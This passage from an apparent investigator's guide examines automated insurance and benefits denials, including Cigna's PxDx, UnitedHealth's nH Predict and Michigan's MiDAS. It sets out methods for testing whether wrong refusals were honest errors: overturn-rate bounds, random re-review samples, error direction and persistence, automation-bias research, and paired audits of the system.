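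The 94 percent figure supports Cigna's point about speed. If the 300,000 refusals were the other 6 percent, the software must have checked about five million claims in those two months and paid most of them without delay. But paying those claims quickly has no bearing on how carefully anyone reviewed the refusals. Speed also can't explain every addition to the list. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage. Cigna was then paying for the test "for all conditions without review", according to an internal presentation, so PxDx could hardly have made those payments faster.

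The same fact helps Cigna, because PxDx replaced automatic payment for this test, not careful review by a doctor. An insurer may reasonably want to pay for a test only when the diagnosis justifies it.

Cigna's description of PxDx as simple could weaken its defense if it ever blamed the software for a wrong refusal. If PxDx only compares codes with a list, every mismatch follows from an entry that somebody wrote or left out, and an investigator can ask who that was. This is true whether or not PxDx is called an algorithm, though many people would use that word for any fixed matching rule. Cigna's statement about savings needs checking against its contracts. Even if all the savings went to clients, an administrator that saves employers money may win more of their business.

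### What 9.6 seconds can prove

An outsider often knows only how many decisions a reviewer made. That may be enough to calculate the most time the reviewer could have spent on each, on average. A doctor who works 160 hours (576,000 seconds) in a month and issues 60,000 refusals has at most 9.6 seconds for each.

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the doctor took no breaks and had no other work. At the average of 1.2 seconds in Cigna's documents, 60,000 refusals would take 20 hours. Reading each file for five minutes would have taken 5,000 hours, a month's work for 31 doctors.

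In 9.6 seconds a doctor can compare two codes with a policy but cannot read a medical history. If the deployer promised a doctor's judgement about the individual patient, the count of refusals is strong evidence that it broke the promise. Before relying on the count, the investigator should confirm what it includes, since one doctor's name might go on a whole team's letters. Former Cigna doctors said the figures were each doctor's total refusals, and Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about them.

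The calculation is consistent with more than one motive. Someone who believed that the list caught only unnecessary tests would see little point in paying doctors to read the files. Muney takes this view, and says PxDx was meant to stop care that Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful. But someone who wanted to refuse valid claims and expected patients to give up would have designed much the same process. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

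The 2014 presentation is better evidence of motive. It estimated that adding the nerve test would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. It also warned of "a negative customer experience" and possible extra costs for patients. Cigna added the test knowing that some customers would be worse off, but this does not establish that it expected to refuse tests they needed. The investigator should ask whether anybody estimated how many of the 17,800 refused tests would be medically necessary, as the benefits director did for her claimants with a test run, and whether anybody checked after the first year.

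A former executive said that some colleagues had thought the process might fall into a legal grey zone, and that the legal department approved it. That makes it hard for Cigna to say nobody saw a problem, although a careful company would also have asked its lawyers.

### What the court has allowed and refused

In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). Cigna's fullest account of the review is in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). Cigna says there that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a refusal. It calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but does not offer another. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted that it had used PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but again denied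 that PxDx is an algorithm.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case. By then, the case had six plaintiffs and three claims.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of the refused benefits | Dismissed for all six | They did not identify the terms of their plans that covered the treatment |
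| Breach of fiduciary duty, the federal duty to run a benefit plan properly for its members | Allowed for Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas | Their plans allegedly promised that a medical director would decide |
| Breach of California's unfair competition law | Allowed for Dababneh and Abbas | State law reserves such refusals for licensed professionals; Rentsch sued too late |

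Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because doctors operated PxDx. Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients allege, cannot even oversee the algorithm. At this stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he has not found that doctors actually spent so little time.

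The other three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, could not show that PxDx had processed their claims. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx refusal generates a separate letter listing the codes and the coverage policy, and that no such letters existed for these three. The patients suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but had no evidence. An investigator should therefore collect claimants' letters before choosing whose case to rely on.

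As in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, the surviving claims depend on who made the decision, so the patients can win without proving a motive. Drozd confirmed that they can seek an order to change how Cigna handles claims.

Drozd allowed the patients to amend the dismissed claims, but they chose not to. By August 2026 only Dababneh and Rentsch remained as plaintiffs, so Dababneh alone has the California claim. According to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses, partly in coordination with *Snyder*, a similar case in Connecticut. The two sides proposed that the patients file their arguments for a class action by 29 October 2026 and that Cigna respond in January 2027. The existing schedule set a trial for November 2027. The 2025 order therefore remains the main ruling on whether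 a signature counts as a decision.

### How often reviewers follow wrong advice

A deployer may say that it gave its reviewers enough time and freedom, and that they trusted the system too much. This is plausible because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output and discount evidence against it, which researchers first described in aviation.

Dratsch and colleagues ran one of the clearest experiments, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

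| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists could see the whole image and faced no penalty from an employer for disagreeing, but most followed the wrong suggestions. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in ordinary practice, because it was designed to build their trust in the system before giving them wrong suggestions 30 percent of the time.

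Other studies find far less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) recorded automation bias at rates of 9.0 percent among the American public and 3.9 percent among cadets at the West Point military academy. In a small simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that the odds of deferring were about a tenth as high among those with more training. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when the system's answer is harder to check, and that giving them an explanation does not reliably help.

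*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers a reason for the variation. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. Several of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that many participants deferred because they had no incentive to check.

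Reviewers can resist a system's recommendations. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes a study of American call workers who screened reports of child maltreatment with a risk score that was accidentally faulty. The score influenced them, but they made reasonable choices about which errors to overrule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their old habits. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that human recruiters on a recruitment platform produced shortlists that were fairer to women and men than those the AI produced alone, and that more deliberation made the outcomes fairer still.

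### Whether the deployer arranged the deference

Automation bias can explain why a reviewer with a full file and enough time agreed with a wrong refusal, but it explains much less about a reviewer who never saw the file. According to former employees, Cigna's process did not put the patient's history in front of its doctors, so they did not weigh the software's answer against it. Cigna designed that process, so it had at least arranged for the doctors to sign quickly.

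Where the facts are less stark, an investigator can use three comparisons.

The most useful comparison is between refusals and approvals. Someone who trusts a system too much should accept its wrong approvals about as readily as its wrong refusals. If caseworkers at the benefits office confirm 99 percent of refusals but reverse 20 percent of approvals, general trust in the program is a poor explanation, and the investigator should look for a rule or target that favours refusing. The comparison is fair only if the program's error rates are similar for refusals and approvals. It isn't possible for Cigna's PxDx, because the doctors saw only the refusals. Sending only refusals to a doctor is normally a safeguard, so it should not by itself count against Cigna.

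The timing of a drop in reversals also helps show its cause. If reviewers reversed 15 percent of refusals before a new speed target was introduced and 2 percent afterwards, with the software unchanged, the target is the more likely cause. A slow decline with no change in working conditions would better fit boredom or growing trust in the software.

An investigator can also compare teams that use the same software under different managers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. A deployer controls at least two of these.

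Managers can put pressure on reviewers without mentioning the system or the outcome. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong report the account of Debby Day, a Cigna medical director whose bosses threatened to fire her for working too slowly. She said the way to meet her targets was to "Deny, deny, deny." Nurses had prepared these cases, which were not PxDx claims. Angry Bear's *Click and close* quotes another former Cigna doctor, who said refusing was far quicker than approving because the nurses supplied wording that could justify a refusal. When refusals are quicker, a target that counts only cases per hour favours them, even if the manager who set it never thought about outcomes. According to Angry Bear, Cigna responded that Day was a disgruntled former employee. The time logs for approvals and refusals would be better evidence than either side's description.

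Reviewers' deference to a system can become evidence against a deployer even if nobody arranged it. Suppose the benefits director learns from an internal check that caseworkers confirm nine out of ten wrong refusals. If she retrains them and gives them more time, she has treated the deference as a fault. If she changes nothing and keeps telling claimants that a person decides each case, she has chosen to rely on a review that she knows does not protect them.

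### How a reviewer without power takes the blame

Adensamer and colleagues describe how introducing a system can reduce a reviewer's influence without reducing their responsibility. Managers choose the software and expect staff to handle more cases. Staff then have less time per case to check a system they may not understand or have permission to correct. But their job descriptions still make them answerable for the decisions, and a wrong decision can easily be traced to them from the refusal letter.

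The medical director who signed van Terheyden's first refusal letter did not need to open the patient's file, according to ProPublica. Van Terheyden could not tell from the letter who had decided which diagnoses would justify a vitamin D test. A reviewer in this position absorbs blame for a system they barely control, which Elish calls being in a moral crumple zone.

Adensamer and colleagues built a questionnaire, VerA, that an investigator could adapt. Its questions cover who is responsible if the system misses its targets or staff use it incorrectly, and who has authority to change how it works, correct its data or switch it off. VerA flags any area in which a person is responsible but has no authority to make changes. At the benefits office, for example, the caseworker would answer for each refusal, but only the director could change the threshold. VerA also flags areas for which nobody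 is responsible, which the team calls a *responsibility vacuum*.

Adensamer and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility can never exceed their scope for making decisions. That does not excuse every reviewer. A doctor who signs 60,000 refusals in a month knows that they have not read 60,000 files, and could object or decline to sign. Staff records may show what penalties they would have faced for doing so, which is another reason to obtain those records before interviewing anyone. Reviewers can describe what the screen showed, what happened when they disagreed and whom they told, so an investigator who treats them as the main suspects may lose the best witnesses.

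## Test whether the errors are honest

Hurried reviewers explain how wrong refusals reach claimants, but well-meaning organisations have hurried reviewers too. The errors themselves can provide further evidence of what the deployer wanted. An honest error here means one that the deployer neither wanted nor knowingly tolerated. An investigator can check for honesty by measuring the errors' size (how many decisions were wrong), direction (whether they favoured the deployer) and persistence (how long they continued after the deployer knew).

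### What an overturn rate can prove

Public arguments about the size of an error rate usually rely on the *overturn rate*, the share of appeals that succeed. The 90 percent error rate that the patients suing UnitedHealth attribute to nH Predict is an overturn rate. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* alleges this rate "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims their clients believe but cannot yet prove. It also says that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal.

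Suppose both figures are right and UnitedHealth issues 100,000 denials. Then 200 patients appeal and 180 of them win. Those 180 denials were wrong and the other 20 were presumably right, but nobody has checked the remaining 99,800. The complaint's figures are therefore consistent with an error rate anywhere from 0.18 percent, if all the unchecked denials were right, to 99.98 percent, if all of them were wrong.

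If people appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *r* of those appeals, the share of all denials that were wrong is at least *a* × *r* and at most 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*).

The marketplace plans behind the 0.2 percent had a much lower overturn rate. Pollitz, Lo and colleagues (2023) found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021* that insurers selling on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, overturned 41 percent of the denials that people appealed. Only about 2 percent of all denials in the data concerned medical necessity, the issue in the nH Predict cases. UnitedHealth Group denies the 90 percent figure and says it appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market, not just its own plans.

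Researchers have since published better figures for Medicare Advantage. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of denied requests in 2024 and at least partly won 80.7 percent of those appeals. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, examined requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. It found that patients appealed 18 percent of denials and won 95 percent of those appeals.

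Appeals succeed much less often for long-term care hospitals. Insurers overturned 36 percent of the appealed denials for these hospitals, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. About a third of patients appealed denials for long-term care and rehabilitation hospitals combined, according to Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, written for the American Medical Association. The last row of the table assumes the same share for long-term care hospitals alone.

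| Denials | Appealed | Overturned | Wrong, at least | Wrong, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, 2021 | 0.19% | 41% | 0.08% | 99.89% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Nursing-facility admission, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Long-term care hospital admission, June 2024 | about 33% | 36% | 12% | 79% |

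Appeals of nursing-facility denials succeeded more than twice as often as appeals of long-term care hospital denials. But a larger share of the hospital patients appealed, so the gap is smaller as a share of all denials, with at least 17 percent proven wrong for nursing facilities and at least 12 percent for the hospitals. A high overturn rate on its own is therefore a poor measure of how many denials were wrong.

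Even the minimum is reliable only if appeals reach the right answer. KFF points out that a denial may be reversed only because the first request lacked a document, in which case the insurer was entitled to refuse it at the time. Appeals can also fail when they should succeed, as Nick van Terheyden's first appeal to Cigna did.

Appealed denials are also unlikely to be typical. Patients and doctors have more reason to appeal when their case is strong, so the overturn rate probably exaggerates the share of wrong denials. But very ill people may abandon strong cases, and so may people who do not know they can appeal. In a 2023 survey cited in KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), only 40 percent of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or independent medical expert.

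In HHS OIG's nursing-facility figures, UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth denied 14 percent of requests, compared with 11 percent at insurers that processed their own, and insurers later overturned 97 percent of its appealed denials. UnitedHealth says that its coordinators stopped consulting the nH Predict program for prior authorization in May 2023, a year before the month the figures cover. If that is true, the figures reflect naviHealth's staff and rules rather than nH Predict, whose effect on how long patients stay is a separate question.

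### Re-reviewing a random sample

An investigator can avoid the problem of untypical appeals by drawing a random sample of all denials, appealed or not, and asking independent experts to decide each one again. If the experts find that 52 of 400 denials were wrong, the estimated error rate among denials is 13 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87 / 400), or 3.3 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 9.7 and 16.3 percent. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on how many denials the deployer issued. Halving the margin would take a sample of about 1,600 files.

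HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used this method. HHS OIG listed every denial that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, then drew random samples of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. Coding experts compared the cases with Medicare's rules, and doctors read the records wherever medical need was in dispute. One doctor was enough to find a treatment unnecessary, but three had to agree that it was necessary, which biased the method slightly towards the insurers.

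After excluding three ineligible cases, HHS OIG estimated that 13.3 percent of denied prior authorization requests had met Medicare's rules, with a 95 percent range of 8.9 to 19.3 percent. Insurers reversed some of these wrong denials within three months, mostly after an appeal, but those reversals made up only 2.8 percent of all denials. Counting reversals would therefore have found only about a fifth of the wrong denials. Using the overturn rate on appeal would have overstated the share of wrong denials by a much larger margin, since an earlier HHS OIG study put that rate at about 75 percent for 2014 to 2016.

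The insurers' trade group, America's Health Insurance Plans, called the review misleading and pointed out that insurers had approved 95 percent of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). That figure is a share of requests, while the review's 13.3 percent is a share of denials, so both can be right. If insurers deny 5 percent of requests and 13.3 percent of those denials are wrong, they wrongly deny about one request in 150. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that they refuse care wholesale, but it doesn't explain why more than one in eight denials was wrong.

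No error rate proves dishonesty by itself, but a high one makes it harder to believe that nobody noticed. If 13 percent of denials are wrong, a manager who opens ten denied files at random has about a 75 percent chance of finding at least one wrong denial. If the deployer says it was unaware of the problem, the investigator should ask whether anyone ever checked a sample of that size.

The causes of the errors usually reveal more than their number. HHS OIG traced many of the wrong prior authorization denials to rules that insurers had added to Medicare's own. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Somebody wrote that rule, so the refusal was not a slip, but that person may have thought the rule sensible and lawful. Medicare's guidance was too vague for HHS OIG to decide whether some of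 these rules were permissible.

An estimated 18.1 percent of refusals to pay were wrong. Most of the wrong refusals in the sample had more ordinary causes, such as a reviewer overlooking a document or nobody updating the system. These look much more like honest errors, unless the deployer chose to leave them uncorrected.

### Which way the errors fall

HHS OIG sampled only denials, so its review could not show whether insurers made similar mistakes in patients' favour. To find that out, an investigator needs a second random sample, drawn from approvals. The benefits office's test run covers both kinds of mistake.

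| | Threshold 80 | Threshold 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims refused | 200 of 9,000 (2.2%) | 1,100 of 9,000 (12.2%) |
| Invalid claims paid | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Effect of the errors on the office's budget | Costs it $1.2 million | Saves it $4.0 million |

The director could say that her new threshold is more even-handed, because the program now wrongly denies 12 percent of valid claims and wrongly approves 10 percent of invalid ones. A claimants' lawyer could reply that it makes eleven false denials for every false approval. Both are correct, because valid claims outnumber invalid ones by nine to one. Money is the better measure of whose interest the errors serve. With no mistakes, the office would withhold $4.0 million a year. It withheld $2.8 million at a threshold of 80 and $8.0 million at a threshold of 50.

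How the two kinds of mistake changed also helps to identify the cause. When someone lowers a threshold, false denials rise and false approvals fall, as they did here. A fault that scrambles the data would normally increase both. This helps test the claim that a bug was responsible, but it can't rule out every bug. If the vendor had changed the scale of the scores without telling anyone, the result would look just like a lower threshold. The configuration history should show which of these happened.

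Comparisons between deployers are less reliable. In 2024 UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of its Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests, the highest share among the large insurers that KFF compared, and Elevance denied 4.2 percent, the lowest. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and Elevance 3.0, so each denied about 13 requests for every 100 members. UnitedHealth had recently cut the number of services that need approval. If those were services it nearly always approved, its denial rate would have risen without any change in how it judged the remaining requests.

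A high denial rate does not imply a profit motive either. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, denied 22.9 percent of prior authorization requests in 2024. It requires approval for only a few services, many of which it chose because of past overuse, so we would expect it to deny a larger share of requests.

Several other innocent causes can produce a lopsided pattern:

- People complain about refusals and keep quiet about payments they should not have received. A file of complaints will contain almost nothing but false denials, however evenly the system errs.
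- The deployer checks only one kind of decision. A fraud team that re-examines payments will correct false approvals and never come across a false denial.
- One mistake is worse than the other, as a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm.
- Missing paperwork leads to a refusal by default, so errors by doctors and claimants all push the same way.
- The deployer is correcting an earlier imbalance, such as years of paying invalid claims.

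A deployer may check only payments, and not refusals, out of habit or because of the law. But Hayne counted a similar habit against banks that monitored their fee income and never the service they owed. An investigator can ask whether anybody proposed checking refusals too, what it would have cost, and who turned it down.

A comparison over time avoids many of these difficulties, because a deployer's customers and legal duties usually change less from year to year than they differ between deployers. The Senate report's figures for UnitedHealth show refusals rising after naviHealth arrived, but refusal rates alone don't show whether the extra refusals were correct. The investigator should therefore have reviewers re-examine random samples of decisions from before and after the system's introduction, with the files mixed so that reviewers don't know which period each comes from. Reviewers should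 apply the rules in force when each decision was made.

With 400 denials from each period, a rise in the share of wrong ones from 13 to 20 percent would be more than chance normally produces, but a rise to 16 percent would not. Checking approvals the same way would show whether the system had become worse in general or only worse for claimants.

### What the deployer did once it knew

A large and profitable error can begin by accident. The deployer's response is often better evidence of its state of mind than the error itself, because once it knew about the error, it was choosing whether to let it continue. The investigator needs to know when the harm began, when the first credible warning came, when somebody confirmed the problem, and when the harm stopped. It also matters whether the deployer corrected the old decisions or only changed the new ones.

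The health program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 is an example of a serious error followed by cooperation. American health systems used it to select patients with complex needs for extra care. The program predicted what each patient would cost, but health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, 17.7 percent of the chosen patients were Black, compared with the 46.5 percent who would have been without the disparity.

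When the researchers approached the program's maker, it repeated their analysis on its own national data and confirmed the result. It then worked with them on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 percent. A maker that wanted to exclude Black patients would have had little reason to do this. Its response is weaker evidence about the health systems that bought the program, since some of them may have been content with the original target. An investigator would want to know when each health system learned of the problem and whether it changed its settings.

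In *ASIC v AMP Financial Planning* (2022), a case brought by Australia's corporate regulator, the court accepted that a coding error had caused AMP companies to charge fees wrongly. Hayne had refused to accept error as the explanation for the financial industry's fees as a whole. Both conclusions can be right, because even an industry that overcharges deliberately will have some genuine software faults.

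A claimed coding error is also fairly easy to check. If the error caused the harm, the harm should begin when somebody installed the faulty code, affect every account the code handled (including any where the fault cost the company money) and end with the repair. If overcharging began earlier, or continued for customers whose accounts had already been corrected, the error is at most part of the explanation. Even a proven coding error explains only how the harm started. If customers complained in the first month and the company didn't repair the code until the thirtieth, the company has to explain the delay separately.

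### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a much larger error, and the state took years to correct it. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state's auditor found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency hired private vendors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, partly to reduce fraud and raise revenue.

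MiDAS decided fraud cases automatically from 1 October 2013 to 31 August 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023). It looked back six years, so some of the claims dated from 2007. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024), the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that large fines had been imposed automatically. People lost benefits, wages and tax refunds, and some lost their homes.

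Bridge Magazine reported that an internal state review of more than 20,000 fraud claims found the computer wrong 93 percent of the time. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* says that rate applies to findings no human had reviewed. The state then reviewed all 62,784 cases from the period, which involved 49,910 people. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) says the state reversed 85 percent of the accusations, though this too may cover only those the computer decided alone. Because the state re-examined every case, these figures do not have the weakness of an overturn rate, which covers only the cases people appealed.

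With an error rate of 93 percent, an official who opened two files at random would have had a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one false accusation. Either nobody checked the files, or someone did and let the system keep running. Once people began to contest their accusations, their lawyers found that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. Each such case was a dated warning, so an investigator could establish how many the agency received before August 2015 and who read the results.

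The state's later conduct was mixed. It stopped the automatic decisions after 23 months. In 2017 it announced refunds of $20.8 million and settled a first lawsuit. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the agreement included safeguards to ensure claimants heard about an accusation and had time to respond. But a second lawsuit, which claimants filed in 2015 over the seizure of their property, went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In 2019 the court limited it to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, and in 2022 it held that they could seek damages.

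The parties then agreed on $20 million for about 3,000 people, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic decisions ended. In the State of Michigan's (2022) announcement, Attorney General Dana Nessel still spoke of residents "harmed by this error".

Fighting a lawsuit does not show that the original harm was deliberate, because honest defendants also dispute what they owe. The settlement did not establish intent either. The agency had a financial motive and removed the human check, but the auditor had given it a legitimate reason to pursue overpayments. These facts fit recklessness or carelessness better than a plan to accuse innocent people. If an internal report from 2014 showed the reversal rate and listed a senior official among its recipients, the agency's conduct in the remaining months of operation would look much worse.

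### Avoiding the knowledge

Persistence is harder to assess when a deployer has partial knowledge. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers as a group lost more than eight in ten prior authorization appeals every year from 2019 to 2024. They report these results to the government themselves, so they almost certainly know about them. They can fairly say that the overturn rate is not the error rate, but an insurer that makes this argument for six years could have estimated its error rate by re-reviewing a few hundred files. If it never did, the investigator should ask who decided against it.

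An insurer may only need to review its files to find wrong denials. Some insurers discovered wrong denials while preparing files for HHS OIG in 2019, and reversed them without an appeal. In the sample, insurers also reversed every wrong prior authorization denial that anybody had appealed. An insurer that concedes each appeal but keeps the rule that caused the denial is treating the patients who complain as exceptions and still saving money on the rest.

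The excuse for some of those rules has since weakened. Since the 2024 plan year, federal rules have barred Medicare Advantage insurers from using prior authorization to make coverage more restrictive than traditional Medicare's. Insurers may add criteria only where Medicare's own are not fully established. An insurer that required an X-ray before a CT scan in 2019 could plausibly say that the guidance was unclear, but that would be much harder to argue for the same requirement in 2025 where, under Medicare's own rule, no prior test is generally needed.

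Bant argues that when liability depends on finding a guilty individual, organisations have an incentive to divide up knowledge, for instance through information silos. The persistence test has the same weakness if an investigator applies it too literally. A company that audits its system, records an 8 percent error rate and takes six months to fix it creates clear evidence that it knew about the errors, while a competitor with a 20 percent error rate and no audits creates none. Counting only what a deployer knew would penalise the more careful company, so the investigator should also establish what a competent organisation would have measured.

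Correcting a single case can also have a short-lived effect. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* alleges that when a patient wins an appeal, UnitedHealth immediately requests new medical records and starts the process of ending coverage again. The company denies this. Medicare requires insurers to reassess patients from time to time, so a new review is not suspicious in itself. Comparing the number of days between a successful appeal and the next denial with the normal interval between reviews would provide better evidence than either side's description.

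### Combining the tests

The size of the errors can by itself establish that a system harmed people, and their direction that the harm benefited the deployer financially. Their persistence can establish that the deployer accepted the harm, but only if someone with authority knew about it. Different combinations of size, direction and persistence support different explanations for the errors.

| Wrong decisions | Whom they favoured | After the deployer knew | Explanation to test first |
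|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Neither side consistently | It fixed the system | A defect or a poor purchase |
| Many | The deployer | It fixed the system and repaid people | An honest error that lasted because nobody had reason to look |
| Many | The deployer | It changed nothing | The deployer accepted the errors for the money |
| Few | The deployer | It changed nothing | A defensible trade-off, or a rule aimed at a small group |
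| Many | The people it judged | It changed nothing | Incompetence, or a policy of generosity |

The fourth row is why a low overall error rate isn't enough to rule out intent. If only 1 percent of denials are wrong but all the wrong ones concern the same expensive treatment, they may result from a deliberate rule. HHS OIG found a difference of this kind in nursing-facility requests in 2024, when insurers denied 40 percent of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes and 11 percent of the rest. Some residents may already have been receiving the care they needed. Re-reviewing a random sample from each group could check this.

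A quick repair can also mislead. A deployer may act within a week because it is honest or because a journalist has called, and the investigator cannot tell which without knowing when the first internal warning arrived. A slow repair may reflect a difficult technical problem, but the deployer could still have paused the refusals while it worked on the problem. The minutes of the meeting where it decided not to pause them should explain why.

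In the benefits office case, the newspaper published its story eight months after the director lowered the threshold. If she had received a summary of complaints in the third month and left the threshold at 50, she would struggle to describe the next five months of refusals as errors. If she first learned of any complaints from the newspaper, then restored the old threshold within days and paid the claimants what they were owed, that would count in her favour. But the test run would still count against her, because it had shown her the 1,100 false denials before she made the change.

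## Audit what the system does

The benefits director's test run counted both the savings and the false denials at a threshold of 50. If a deployer never ran such a test, or will not hand over the results, an investigator may have to test the system directly. What a test can prove depends on how much of the system the investigator can access.

### What each level of access can answer

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. With *white-box* access, the auditor can also inspect the system's inner workings, such as its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). *Outside-the-box* access covers material about the system, including its documentation, training data and internal evaluations. An outsider often has less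 than any of these, perhaps only a set of decisions about other people.

| Access | What the investigator can do | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Count results in letters, claims files or published data | Do the results favour the deployer? | Whether the favoured cases were also the stronger ones |
| Chosen inputs | Submit invented or altered cases | Does the deployer's gain change the result when the merits stay the same? | Why the system responds that way |
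| Code, weights and training data | Read the formula, change its settings, retrain it | How much does that gain count, and where did it enter? | Whether anyone meant it to |
| Design records | Read specifications, test runs and emails | Who made the choice, and what did they expect? | Whether the live system matches the records |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it provides evidence about the actual system. Design records may describe a version that the deployer never installed. But of the levels of access, only design records bear directly on what anyone wanted, so an investigator who has to choose should first decide whether the dispute is about what the system does or why it does it. For example, the patients suing UnitedHealth may read about nH Predict's goals but not its source code, and that access suits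 a dispute about purpose.

### How a paired test works

A paired test runs a case through a system twice, changing one detail the second time. To detect the deployer's interest, the investigator changes a detail that affects the deployer's revenue but not the merits of the case.

1. Find a feature that changes what the deployer earns. A company that reviews scan requests, as EviCore does, gains more from a refusal under a risk contract than under a flat fee.
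2. Check that the feature has no legitimate bearing on the result. Here, both insurers would have to cover scans on the same terms.
3. Collect realistic cases and include plenty of borderline ones, because a very strong or very weak request will probably get the same answer under either contract.
4. Submit both versions of each case in random order, with everything else identical.
5. Count the pairs in which the result changed, and note the direction.
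6. Repeat the exercise with a change that should matter to nobody, such as a new reference number, to see how often results change anyway.

Suppose an auditor submits 200 scan requests to a hypothetical review company, once under each contract.

| | Approved under flat fee | Refused under flat fee |
|---|---|---|
| Approved under risk contract | 150 | 4 |
| Refused under risk contract | 20 | 26 |

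The company refuses 46 requests (23 percent) under the risk contract and 30 (15 percent) under the flat fee, a difference of 8 percentage points. In the 24 pairs where the decision changed, it refuses 20 only under the risk contract and 4 only under the flat fee. If the contract made no difference, the refusal in each of these pairs would be equally likely to fall under either contract, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur less than twice in a thousand tests.

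The test shows that the risk contract causes extra refusals, but not that those refusals are wrong. The company may be approving scans too readily under the flat fee because it has no reason to look closely. Independent doctors could settle this by reading the 20 files that the company refused only under the risk contract.

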